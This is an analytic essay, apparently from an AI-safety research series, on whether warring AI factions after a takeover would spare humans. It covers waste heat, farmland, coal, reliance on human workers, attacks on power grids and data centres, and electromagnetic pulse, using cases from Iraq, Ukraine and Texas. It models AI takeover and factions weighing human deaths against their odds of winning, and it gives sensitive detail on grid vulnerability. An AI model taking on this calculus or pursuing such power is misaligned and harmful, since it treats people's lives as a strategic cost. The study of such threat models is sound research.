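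Greenblatt estimates a roughly 20% chance that a small motivation would be insufficient for one or more of these reasons. That estimate covers AI takeovers in general, including those in which one AI wins quickly or several agree to divide the spoils. In a war between near equals, the chance should be considerably higher.

### How soon the planet gets too hot

People and a growing machine economy can share the Earth only until the economy makes it too hot. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts this waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface today, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. If waste heat grew about sixtyfold, which takes six doublings, it would reach 2.4 watts per square metre. That is 1% of absorbed sunlight and roughly three-fifths of the effect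 of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

Balbi and Lingam use a simple energy balance to estimate the warming. If *q* is the ratio of waste heat to absorbed sunlight, and T₀ is the planet's starting temperature in kelvins, the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × ((1 + q)^(1/4) − 1)

With T₀ at 288 and *q* at 0.01, this comes to 0.7°C. The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Doubling carbon dioxide is usually estimated to warm the planet by 3°C. If waste heat warmed it as effectively as carbon dioxide does, the warming would be about 1.8°C. That would do serious damage, but most people would survive.

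Each further doubling of the economy roughly doubles the warming. Under the formula, warming reaches 10°C, enough to make much of the inhabited world dangerously hot, after just under ten doublings. Feedbacks would bring that forward to between eight and nine. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the space company Blue Origin, also calculate when waste heat would bring the surface to the boiling point of water. Starting from today's average temperature, their equation gives between thirteen and fourteen doublings.

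How long that would take depends on the doubling time. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that output would double roughly every year, even with no new technology, if robots and computers replaced all the workers and everything produced went into building more. He bases this on the US government's records of what every industry buys from every other. Part 1 of the technical study makes the same calculation and finds the result in line with earlier ones, including Davidson and Hadshar's of 2025. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* allows for faster construction and cheaper, short-lived equipment, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

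| Effect of waste heat | Energy use compared with today | Yearly doubling | Six-month doubling | Monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60 times | 6 years | 3 years | 6 months |
| Warms the planet by 10°C, ignoring feedbacks | 890 times | 10 years | 5 years | 10 months |
| Brings the surface to boiling point | 11,000 times | 13 years | 7 years | 13 months |

If energy use kept growing at 2.1% a year, as it did between 1964 and 2024, the first of these would be about 190 years away. The yearly column is too fast for an economy starting from today's factories, because Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and another two the second. Six doublings would then take around ten years.

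A war that ended before the sixth doubling would never reach the heat limit, so a faction would lose nothing by promising to respect it. In a longer war or arms race, keeping the promise could be ruinous, because a faction that stopped growing after six doublings would have a sixteenth of the output of a rival that went on to ten.

The faction could avoid warming the Earth with waste heat by moving its growth into space. An economy sixty times the size of today's would be well equipped to do that, and an estimate of a month's delay makes sense if the move is nearly complete when the heat becomes dangerous. If the move takes a year longer and economies double yearly, the faction would end up half its rival's size. Even then, its restraint would save people only if the rival's industry was not heating the planet anyway.

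Solar power eases the limit somewhat, depending on how efficient the panels are and how reflective the ground is. Most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have turned into heat anyway, so the only new heat comes from light that the ground used to reflect. Balbi and Lingam show that perfectly black, perfectly efficient collectors would add 0.3 watts of heat for every watt of power. The faction would gain almost two more doublings of power use before it reached the same temperature. Panels that convert only a quarter of the light have to cover four times the area for the same power. They would add about 1.2 watts of heat per watt on ground as reflective as the planet's average, which would remove the advantage, but less on dark ground.

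Forethought counts three thousand times today's energy use, or 60,000 TW, as available from sunlight on Earth. Even the perfect collectors could not collect that much without adding 18,000 TW of heat, which would warm the planet by about 10°C according to the energy-balance formula.

### Land and coal

Human bodies need little energy, but producing their food takes a lot of land. Farming and grazing cover about a third of the world's land surface. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* describes thin plastic solar panels that robots would unroll over the ground. In a sunny place, they would deliver about 40 watts per square metre. Panels covering an area about the size of Spain would supply all the energy the world uses today, and covering all the land on Earth would yield about 6,000 TW.

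A faction that spared farmland could still collect about 4,000 TW. It would lose nothing until panels covered all the other land, which is between seven and eight doublings away. After that, it would have a third less energy than an otherwise equal rival that had covered the farms too. If strength were proportional to energy, its chance of beating that rival would be 40% at *m* = 1 and under 2% at *m* = 10. But by then heat would probably have become a serious problem for people, whether or not the factions had spared farmland.

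Competition for particular places could begin much earlier. In about four days, a panel system with storage, built beside the factories it supplies, could generate as much energy as it took to make. If the power had to travel 1,000 kilometres, this would take about ten days. After allowing for the factories that build the panels and for construction delays, the study finds that energy supply could double every ten days at best with panels beside the factories, and every sixteen with panels 1,000 kilometres away. Over eighty days, that would mean eight doublings rather than five. People already live on much of the best land for this, around the factories, ports and power lines. A faction could avoid the conflict by building its new factories in deserts, if it had time to start again there.

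These are limits for idealised designs, some of which use technology that nobody has yet deployed on a large scale. According to the study, robots and chips, which have long supply chains, could limit growth before energy does.

Giving up fossil fuels to protect the climate would be a much larger sacrifice in the early years. Binder estimates that an economy without them would double closer to every two years than every year. If it doubled every two years, it would grow fourfold in four years, while a rival that burned fossil fuels and doubled every year would grow sixteenfold.

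The faction could burn coal now and stop later. If fossil fuel use doubled every year for four years from its present level, it would release about 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. By the usual rule of thumb, that would warm the planet by a little under 0.4°C. Two more doublings would bring total emissions to about 3,400 billion tonnes and total warming to about 1.5°C. A faction that cared about people could therefore match its rival's use of coal for several years without making the planet uninhabitable, though the smoke would kill many people unless the faction filtered the exhaust. It would still have to give up coal eventually, but solar power and batteries might be much cheaper by then, which would reduce the disadvantage of switching.

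### While people still run the economy

The claim that a machine war economy has no use for people holds only if the machines already exist. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the number of humanoid robots made in 2025 at about 16,000. A robot that never stopped could work about four times as many hours a year as a person, so even if each of those robots could do anything a person can, together they would replace only about 70,000 of the world's several billion workers. Output has been doubling every six months, but a shortage of precision gears currently limits it to about 500,000 a year.

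In Davidson and MacAskill's account, an industrial explosion begins with AI directing human labour, and self-replicating machines come later. Binder expects the transition to take several years once AI can do human cognitive work. He thinks factories might employ *more* people during the boom, because investors would pay high prices for anything that could make robots.

A faction that went to war during this phase would depend on people to run its mines, power stations and chip plants. It would keep them alive for the same reason it maintained its machines, not out of residual concern for them.

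A faction would also have a reason to attack the people working for its rival. Suppose two factions are equally strong and 90% of each one's output depends on human labour. If one killed a tenth of the other's workers, and output fell in proportion, the other would lose 9% of its strength. At *m* = 3.42, the attacker's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 58%. If only 5% of output depended on people, the same attack would raise that chance by less than half a percentage point. Automation would therefore remove most of the reason to kill workers and most of the reason to keep them alive.

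The calculation probably overstates the gain from killing workers at random. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. Those displaced workers could also replace the dead. Scarce specialists, such as the engineers who keep a chip plant running, would be more valuable targets, though an AI that could talk a novice through the work would make even them easier to replace. An attacker that targeted such specialists might gain most of the advantage by killing thousands of people rather than millions. Some factories would supply both sides, and their workers would be safer because neither side could kill them without hurting itself.

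Feeding people is also expensive when the economy is small. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every twenty months, while one that reinvested everything would double about every year. After five years, the first would be eight times its original size and the second thirty-two times. A faction in a close race couldn't afford to let people keep consuming at close to their present rate.

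Bare survival would take far less. Suppose it takes a fixed amount of output, equal to a share *c* of what the faction produces at the start, and the faction reinvests the rest. If its output starts at 1 and would otherwise double in a time *T*, then after a time *t* it is

Y = c + (1 − c) × 2^(t/T)

A rival that spent nothing on people would grow to 2^(t/T) times its starting size after time t, where T is the doubling time. If keeping people alive takes 5% of the faction's output at the start, the faction ends up about 5% smaller than its rival. The expense soon becomes a trivial share of its spending, but the faction never makes up for the factories it didn't build in the first years.

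Part of this 5% wouldn't be a handicap, because the rival would have to feed its own workers too. The faction falls behind only by what it spends on people who do no work for the war: children, the old, the sick, and everyone whose job a machine has taken. Early on, that last group is small. By the time machines do nearly everything, it includes almost everybody, and the handicap depends on how far the faction's economy has grown. Feeding them leaves the faction about 0.25% weaker than a rival that lets them starve if its economy grew twentyfold before people stopped being useful, and 2.5% weaker if it only doubled. People would be in the most danger if machines learned to do their jobs well before the faction had enough machines to make feeding people a small share of its output.

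## Attacks on power grids that people and machines share

A faction that kept feeding people could still kill many of them by cutting off a rival's electricity. Almost everything a rival does needs power, and a grid stores very little, so an attack on it takes effect immediately. Such an attack can also require only a small share of the attacker's forces. Griffith (1994), in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*, a study for the US Air Force's Air University, reports that American aircraft flew 215 sorties against Iraq's electricity in 1991, about 1% of their total. Iraq's generating capacity fell from 9,500 megawatts to under 300. A machine war economy would depend on electricity even more than Iraq did, since its workers and soldiers run on it too.

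A blackout kills people mostly through the other systems it stops. Patients on breathing machines are in danger within hours if their backup fails. Hospitals can run generators until the fuel runs out. In winter, homes go cold within a day or two, including many with gas boilers, which need electricity for their controls and pumps. Refrigerated food and medicines spoil. Waterworks stop treating and pumping water, sewage escapes into rivers and wells, and over the following weeks people start to die of infections that clean water would have prevented. How many die depends largely on how long the power is off and whether help arrives.

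### The dispute over deaths in Iraq

In Iraq, hospitals lost power, water purification broke down, and damaged sewage systems contaminated the water supply. Griffith lists several estimates of the toll. William Arkin of Greenpeace attributed 70,000 deaths to the lack of electricity, which would be about one in 260 of Iraq's 18 million people. Beth Osborne Daponte of the US Census Bureau estimated that 100,000 Iraqis died of disease after the war, and some estimates of casualties reached 170,000.

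Griffith believes these figures are well above the number of deaths caused by the loss of electricity. He says they come from a survey of 9,034 households, not from hospital cases, and that the survey did not account for the return of electricity by the summer of 1991. Seventy thousand deaths would be 388 for every 100,000 Iraqis, which he says is almost twenty times Japan's death rate from dysentery and typhoid in 1944.

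The point about the return of electricity is fair, although it still leaves several months of bad water. The comparison with Japan is much weaker. The two Japanese rates he gives, 14.3 and 20.8 per 100,000, add up to 35, so the Iraqi figure would be eleven times as high, not twenty. More importantly, he writes in his own history of the Second World War that American bombers never tried to destroy Japan's power system, so the comparison can't show what happens when a country loses its power system. Hospital records also miss people who die at home, and more people die at home when the hospitals have no power. But war damage and sanctions were also making Iraqis ill, so it is hard to say how many of the deaths were due to the loss of electricity alone.

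If the whole world lost power for as long as Iraq did and people died at the rates in these estimates, the toll would be between 31 and 76 million. A faction committed to keeping *most* people alive could cause such a blackout without breaking its commitment. The real toll might be much higher, because Iraqis could still get some food and medicine from abroad, and a modern city of high-rise flats depends on electricity more than most of Iraq did in 1991.

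### Shorter blackouts and repeated ones

Short blackouts kill far fewer people. In February 2021, a winter storm left more than ten million people in Texas without power, some for several days. The state officially counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from hypothermia, and BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 by comparing all deaths that week with the usual number. Some of these people would have died in the storm even if they had kept power. Even the higher figure is about 7 deaths per 100,000 people who lost power, compared with 388 per 100,000 people in the lowest Iraqi estimate.

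In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO cut off power to about 70% of Serbia with weapons designed to interrupt the supply without destroying the power stations. Engineers restored much of it within a day or so. NATO attacked the grid again later that month with bombs, which did more lasting damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Redefinition of Strategic Airpower* notes that bombing in and around Belgrade drew criticism even though NATO's members had approved every target. The usual estimate that the campaign's bombing killed about 500 civilians excludes anyone who died for lack of power.

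The temporary attack in Serbia suggests a compromise for an AI faction with some concern for people. If the faction needed a rival's machines to stop only for the day of a battle, it could black out the grid for that day and then let the rival repair it. The Texas blackout suggests that this would kill hundreds of people, rather than tens of thousands, in a population of that size. A faction that wanted to wear its rival down over a year could not use this compromise.

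Russia has tried to wear Ukraine down this way since the autumn of 2022. Its strikes in the winter of 2025–26 caused emergency outages for millions of people, according to a UN human rights report described by UN News (2026). Global Issues' *UN details humanitarian toll of strikes on Ukrainian power industry* (2026) says the report counts at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on the central plants that heat most urban homes. Hundreds of thousands of people lost their heating in the country's coldest winter since 2010. United Nations in Ukraine's *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter* (2026) reports that the January attacks also disrupted water supplies while temperatures stayed below freezing.

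The attacks resumed before Ukraine could recover. The UN expected that the country could not restore all its lost generating capacity before the next winter. On 3 November 2026, Russia attacked energy facilities in ten regions. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* describes the attack as the largest of its kind that year. Three thermal power plants owned by the country's largest private energy company stopped generating, and many residents have started to leave Kyiv.

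Nobody has a reliable count of how many Ukrainians the blackouts have killed. *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026) reports that the UN verified 2,514 civilian deaths in 2025, and United Nations in Ukraine gives 1,272 for the six months from December 2025. Both figures count people killed by the violence of the war, so they would normally leave out an old woman who died of pneumonia she caught in an unheated flat.

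Ukraine's government has also worked to keep people alive, with emergency repairs, heated tents and rationing. After an attack in October 2026, officials restricted industry's use of electricity and scheduled hourly outages for every kind of customer, according to EMPR.media's *Russian Drones Massively Attack Energy Facilities in Several Regions, Ukrenergo Says*. An AI faction with no concern for people would have no reason to ration power this way, and could give its machines all they needed and leave households whatever remained.

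### What attackers have gained

Griffith concluded that the United States should stop attacking national power systems, mainly because the attacks had done little to win wars. Bombing destroyed about 90% of North Korea's electricity supply in the Korean War and 85–90% of North Vietnam's in the Vietnam War. Both countries coped with the losses through more help from abroad, and North Vietnam also used portable generators.

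Griffith examined four reasons planners had given for such attacks. One was to break civilian morale, but studies of the Second World War found that people who lost heart seldom turned against their governments. Another was to do enough damage that a country's leaders would back down, but they had usually committed themselves too deeply to do so over lost power stations, and they had electricity of their own. A third was to disable the armed forces, which also had generators and first claim on whatever the grid still supplied. Griffith had seen this himself in 1991, when Iraqi forces shot him down and held him in Baghdad for several weeks. Most of the places they took him had no electricity, but the lights never failed in the military intelligence bunker where they questioned him.

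The fourth reason was to slow war production. Here Griffith thought the attacks could work, because factories can't easily do without electricity. But the war would have to last long enough for weapons to run short, and the enemy would have to be unable to import replacements. He did not expect the United States to fight a war like that in the near future.

Others have judged the military effects in Iraq more favourably. The Defense Department's report on the war, which Griffith quotes, says the early loss of power helped reduce Iraq's ability to respond to attacks. In a passage reproduced by The Danish Peace Academy, Richard G. Davis writes that the loss of power hampered the daily work of government and forced Iraq's air defences onto backup generators, whose fluctuating output planners expected to disrupt computers. An article in War on the Rocks argues more generally that scepticism about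 strategic bombing may have misled policymakers about what air power can do against an equal opponent. None of this shows that the blackout decided the Gulf War, which the coalition would surely have won anyway.

An attack on an AI faction's power supply would come closest to the case in which Griffith thought such attacks could work. Two evenly matched factions might fight a long war of production without outside suppliers. Nearly everything they made would need electricity, and so would the computers that planned the war. A faction can't stockpile most of the thinking it needs to do next month the way a country can stockpile shells before its factories lose power. So the failure of such attacks in Korea and Vietnam is only weak evidence that AI factions would leave each other's grids alone.

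### Who loses power first

Whether a grid attack hurts the rival or mostly hurts people depends partly on how much of the grid's electricity the machines use. Suppose the rival controls the grid and always supplies its machines first. If they normally use a share *x* of the electricity, and the damaged grid can still deliver a share *r* of the normal amount, the machines lose

1 − r/x

of their grid power when *r* is less than *x*, and nothing when it is greater.

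The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that their use would more than double by 2030. The share is much higher in some places, and reached 22% in Ireland in 2024. Iraq's remaining capacity in 1991 was about 6% of its peak demand before the war. If a grid were reduced to that level and data centres were supplied first, those that used 1.5% of the electricity could run as normal, while those that used 22% would lose more than 70% of their power. In both cases, everyone else would lose nearly all of theirs.

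This assumes that the rival can direct the remaining electricity to its machines. Damage to power lines could prevent that. Iraq's transmission network, for example, was down to a quarter of its capacity. A data centre might lose power while a village beside a surviving dam still had it. But a rival that planned for war would probably arrange its connections to favour its machines.

As the machine war economy grew, it would use more of the grid's power, and an attack on the grid would harm it more. Its share could become very large. By Griffith's figures, industry used 92% of the electricity in both Germany and Japan during the Second World War. If machines used 90% of a grid's output and an attack halved that output, a rival that supplied its machines first would cut their power by 44% and leave people with none.

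A rival that still cared somewhat about its own population would be in a harder position. If it kept people's supply at the normal level, its machines would have 40 units of electricity instead of 50, and it would be a fifth weaker than if it had abandoned everyone. It could reduce this handicap to 4% by supplying only waterworks, hospitals and some heating, if these needed a fifth of what people normally use.

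It also matters how much of the machines' power comes from the public grid. Data centres commonly have diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or two, so they can get through a longer blackout only if fuel keeps arriving. Some now have their own power stations. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, ran its Memphis data centre partly on gas turbines at the site from 2024, because it could build them faster than it could get a large enough grid connection. Other developers have since made similar plans.

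AI factions in an industrial race would also want to save time, and they can add power faster by putting solar panels beside their factories than by building them far away. If they did this, most of their machines would stop depending on the public grid as they expanded. The danger to people would then be greatest early in the war, when the factions had taken over existing data centres and factories but still depended on the power stations that served them.

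Once a rival had its own power supply, cutting off the public grid would hurt it only through the people who still worked for it. If the rival no longer needed workers, the attack would waste weapons. Even a faction with no concern for people would have little reason to attack the grid, unless it wanted to use their suffering as a threat.

### Striking the data centre instead

Governments might attack AI facilities before any AI system was fighting for itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens to give it lasting dominance, and that this prospect will deter such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data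 centres or the power plants that serve them, and physical attacks on either. The final stage is large attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to get better at cyberattacks partly to avoid physical ones. They also recommend building large data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack on them would not endanger cities.

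Putting a data centre in a remote place protects people from an explosion there, but it protects them from a blackout only if the data centre has its own power. Hendrycks and colleagues put data centres and their power plants on the same rung of their escalation ladder. That is reasonable for an isolated complex with a private plant, because bombing either one would harm few people outside. If the plant also supplies a city, bombing it is a much more serious act than bombing the data centre. Their proposal is also meant to stop a dangerous project, and one successful attack may be enough to do that. A faction trying to win a war would want to stop as much of its rival's computing as it could, and a public grid might serve hundreds of data centres.

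Iran struck data centres in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. Drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage. According to Fortune, Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was targeted deliberately because such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. It is unknown whether the strikes interrupted any American military work.

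The effects on civilians are better documented. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists outages at the ride-hailing service Careem and the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay, and problems at two large banks' contact centres.

Amazon began advising customers to move elsewhere after the first group of data centres in Bahrain failed in March. Most had left by the time a second group failed in April, which took the company's whole Bahrain region offline. In September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in that region or in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

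Losses like these could become deadly if hospitals or waterworks relied on a building that was attacked. Even so, a bank can move its records to another country in a few weeks, which a city can't do with its water supply. A faction that wanted to spare people could warn them to move their data before it attacked, but the warning would also help its rival.

### The substitution cost

A direct strike usually harms fewer people than a grid attack, so a faction's handicap from sparing the grid depends on the substitution cost. Suppose a grid attack would remove a share *g* of the rival's strength, and the best attack that spares people would remove a smaller share *a*. If the rival is otherwise equal and does not hold back, the faction's handicap is

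h = (g − a) / (1 − a)

In a simple example, two equal factions depend on public grids to the same degree, and each has enough weapons for one large raid. A raid on the other faction's grid would stop 40% of the machines that draw power from it, after allowing for backup and rationing. A raid on data centres and factories would destroy 20% of all the other faction's machines, wherever they got their power. If every machine depends on the grid, *g* is 40% and *a* is 20%, and a faction that renounces grid attacks has a handicap of 25%. If only half the machines depend on the grid, *g* falls to 20%, the same as *a*, and the faction has no handicap.

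The result changes if each faction has enough weapons to carry out both raids. The restrained faction would then have struck the data centres anyway, so it gives up the grid attack and has nothing to substitute for it.

| Machines that depend on the public grid | Handicap with one raid | Chance of winning | Handicap with both raids | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 27% | 40% | 15% |
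| 75% | 12.5% | 39% | 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 20% | 32% |
| 25% | 0 | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| None | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The chances of winning come from the contest formula with *m* set to 3.42, the value for battles in the Second World War. The raid sizes are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When weapons are scarce, sparing the grid doesn't lower a faction's chance of winning as long as direct strikes work at least as well as strikes on the grid. Sparing it when weapons are plentiful does lower that chance, unless the rival's machines run without the grid.

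Missiles may well be scarce in a war between equals, but cyberattacks might not be, since a faction can copy software at almost no expense. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If attackers kept that advantage in a war between AI factions, the columns for both raids would be the more realistic ones. They might not keep it, because each faction would presumably defend its systems far better than today's electricity companies do. A single weapon that blacked out a wide area, such as an electromagnetic pulse, would also make it easier to attack everything at once.

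When both raids are available, a faint concern for people would rarely be enough to make a faction spare the grid. At the same value of *m*, a faction that just meets Greenblatt's threshold for large concern would accept a handicap of at most about 0.12% to save all of humanity. Sparing the grid would exceed that limit if as little as 0.3% of the rival's machines depended on it. If every life counts equally, the faction would accept a reduction of only about 1 in 80 million in its chance of winning the war to prevent a blackout in one country that would kill 100,000 people.

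A longer war can reverse this comparison. Iraq had its electricity back within about five months, whereas Amazon still had not restored its Bahrain region after six. Amazon had less reason to hurry than a faction at war would, but a faction that lost its data centres would also need new chips, while one that lost only its power could switch the old ones back on. If the war lasts a year and the rival repairs its grid after four months, the 40% loss averages about 13% over the year. That is less than the 20% from direct strikes, provided the destroyed machines stay out of action. A faction that could make only one raid would then do better to attack the data centres, even if all of them used the public grid, but in a war that lasted only a month it would do better to attack the grid.

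Protecting data centres from direct strikes can also make the grid a more tempting target. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began revising its plans for a large AI data-centre project, and The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* says the options include dispersed sites and underground, blast-resistant buildings. In the example with one raid, suppose such measures cut the damage from a direct strike from 20% to 10%. A faction whose rival drew half its power from the grid could previously spare the grid without any handicap. Sparing it would now give the faction a handicap of 11% and reduce its chance of winning to 40%. If the rival also gave its buried data centres their own power, the faction would gain little from attacking the city's supply.

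## Electromagnetic pulse and other weapons with wide effects

A buried data centre with its own power station can keep running when the public grid fails. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) might still stop it, because the pulse can damage electronics directly as well as bring down the grid. The pulse also hits a whole region at once, so spare parts and repair crews can't come from undamaged areas nearby. Experts have disputed for more than twenty years how well HEMP works. If it works as well as some fear, renouncing it would seriously handicap a faction, because it would be very hard to replace.

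### How the pulse arises

The gamma rays from a nuclear explosion high above the ground knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off an intense burst of radio waves over everything within sight of the explosion. The burst doesn't seem to hurt people directly, but it endangers them by disabling machines they depend on. According to the *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2004), by the EMP Commission, which Congress set up, the scientific literature reports no direct effects on people at these strengths.

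Engineers divide the pulse into three parts. The first, E1, lasts a tiny fraction of a second. Any wire in its path acts as an antenna, and a longer wire generally picks up more energy. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) gives the example of a one-centimetre antenna, which would pick up 500 volts at the benchmark field strength of 50,000 volts per metre. That could be enough to destroy the small components connected to it.

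The second part, E2, resembles lightning. Power grids already have protection against lightning, although E1 might have disabled some of it a moment earlier.

The third part, E3, can last for minutes. The explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field, which creates an electric field that drives a current through the ground and through long power lines. The electric field is weak. The Electric Power Research Institute, or EPRI (2019), which electricity companies fund, puts it at tens of volts per kilometre in the worst place. But the voltage adds up along a line, so at 20 volts per kilometre, a 200-kilometre line would collect 4,000 volts. Grid transformers are built for a current that reverses many times a second, and this one flows almost steadily in one direction. It heats the transformers and makes them draw extra power that the grid needs to keep up its voltage. If enough transformers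 do this at once, the voltage collapses and the region loses power. In 1989 a solar storm brought down Quebec's grid in much the same way, leaving about six million people without power for about nine hours.

### Evidence from tests

In July 1962 the United States detonated a nuclear weapon high above Johnston Island in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, 1,400 kilometres away, the electromagnetic pulse tripped circuit breakers, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telecommunications relay station. It also put out 36 strings of streetlights, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, though most of Hawaii's lights stayed on.

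Hawaii is a poor guide to what would happen on a continent today. Its power lines were too short to collect much of E3, and the electrical equipment of 1962 was sturdier than modern microelectronics. Soviet tests over Central Asia the same year may be a better guide, since long lines ran beneath them. Soviet scientists reported damage to overhead and buried cables 600 kilometres away, as well as blown fuses and failed power supplies. No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since 1962, so nobody has seen what a pulse would do to a modern grid.

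The EMP Commission reported in 2004 that one attack might well take out at least 70% of America's electrical service instantly, and that recovery would take months to years. E1 could disable the devices that protect large equipment just before E3 arrived to damage it. Most large power stations need outside power to start, and engineers would have to restart the grid while the telephones, fuel supplies and transport they needed were also failing for lack of electricity.

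The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) describes tests on the electronic controls that run power stations, pipelines and factories. Every system failed in the simulated pulse, but the failures varied a good deal. A device might work poorly through one connection, suffer physical damage at another and be unaffected at a third. The simulator didn't reproduce every feature of a real pulse, so the commission had to use judgement in applying the results. Many real installations could fare worse than the ones tested, because the test cables were only 25 feet long and the commission calculated that a 200-foot cable would pick up a surge about seven times as large.

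### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The preface to the 2008 report warns that "many people may ultimately die" if large parts of the grid stay down for long, but gives no number. The often-repeated figure of up to 90% of Americans comes from an exchange in Congress that year. Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman who had long campaigned on the subject, described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which nine-tenths of the population dies within a year of an attack. He asked William Graham, the commission's chairman, whether this was realistic.

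Graham thought the figure was in the correct range. *First Truths* (2016), from High Frontier, a group that campaigns for missile defence, quotes his reasoning. He said the country had never lost its infrastructure while 300 million people lived there, most of whom couldn't provide their own food, and that about 30 million could probably survive in a "basically rural economy".

Graham's estimate rests on how many people the land might support without modern industry, not on a model of how long the power would be off. Thirty million is roughly the population of the United States in 1860. By 1900, when hardly any farms had electricity, the country had 76 million people, about a quarter of 300 million. Americans in 1900 had horses, hand tools and the skills to use them, so this comparison doesn't show that Graham was too pessimistic. But his reasoning assumes that the whole country loses its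 infrastructure for long enough that people starve, and that little help comes from abroad. If any large region kept its power, or got it back within a few weeks, the toll would be far lower.

### A milder estimate

EPRI expects much less lasting damage. EPRI (2017) found that a single attack would put only a limited number of the grid's large transformers at risk of overheating. Another EPRI study, of E3 alone, found that voltage could collapse across several states or more, but none of its scenarios brought down the grid nationwide.

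EPRI (2019) then completed a three-year study that included laboratory tests and attack scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. EPRI concluded that E1 and E3 together could black out a region while doing minimal damage to large transformers. According to Power Magazine, EPRI expected power to return about as quickly as after other large blackouts, provided that grid operators had already installed protection against E1. The forecast therefore describes a better-protected grid than the one that existed. EPRI was also unsure how damaged relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when something goes wrong, would behave during a real attack.

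EPRI examined only the transmission system. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI expert Randy Horton warned against concluding that EPRI had solved the problem, because a pulse would hit everything else too.

Within months, the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) commended EPRI for its work but warned that a government relying on its methods and conclusions would leave the grid without effective protection. Nearly 200 people from the armed forces, government, universities and industry attended the meeting where the review began, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019).

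Electricity companies and defence specialists agree that a pulse could black out several states. They disagree about how much further the blackout would spread and how much equipment would need replacing. The amount of equipment to replace would largely determine how long people went without power. Each side has an interest in its own answer, since the companies would have to pay for much of the protection that the specialists recommend.

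Later work has not settled the matter. The EMP Commission described its last main report, *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018), as "necessarily limited" because it couldn't finish the work Congress had given it. EPRI revisited its transformer calculations in *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022). In May 2024 the strongest solar storm in two decades caused no major blackout, which is mildly encouraging about E3. But the commission thought E3 could match the largest storm on record, and a solar storm has no equivalent of E1.

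The likely number of deaths depends heavily on who is right in this dispute. If 100 million Americans lost power and died at the rate seen in the Texas blackout of 2021, about 7,000 would die. If 70% of the country lost power and people died at the lowest rate estimated for Iraq, around 900,000 would die. Graham's answer implies about 300 million deaths.

### Using the pulse against an AI

Vermeer considered a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) as a last resort for the United States against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He focused on E1, the fast first part of the pulse, which might destroy the electronics the AI ran on, and found its likely effect "highly uncertain". The effect depends on each device's wiring, position and shielding, and he thinks no one could know what it would be without an actual pulse.

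Large data centres may be among the harder targets to damage. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, which would cut the 500 volts in Vermeer's example to 50. Masonry and concrete give less protection, though still a significant amount. Many modern devices can also withstand static electricity, which would help against E1. The power lines outside are much more exposed, so the pulse might do the AI more harm by cutting off its electricity than by destroying its chips.

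Vermeer gives four conditions for an attack to make sense. The pulse would have to do enough damage, and the United States would need enough suitable weapons to cover the targets. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers would also have to not retaliate against what would look like the start of a nuclear war. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide attack, and concludes that HEMP may not be a viable option.

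An electromagnetic pulse would cause massive collateral damage, especially to electricity supplies. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover while people still lacked the computers and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer thinks that if the AI were in a known group of data centres, the authorities would probably do better to cut the power to that area.

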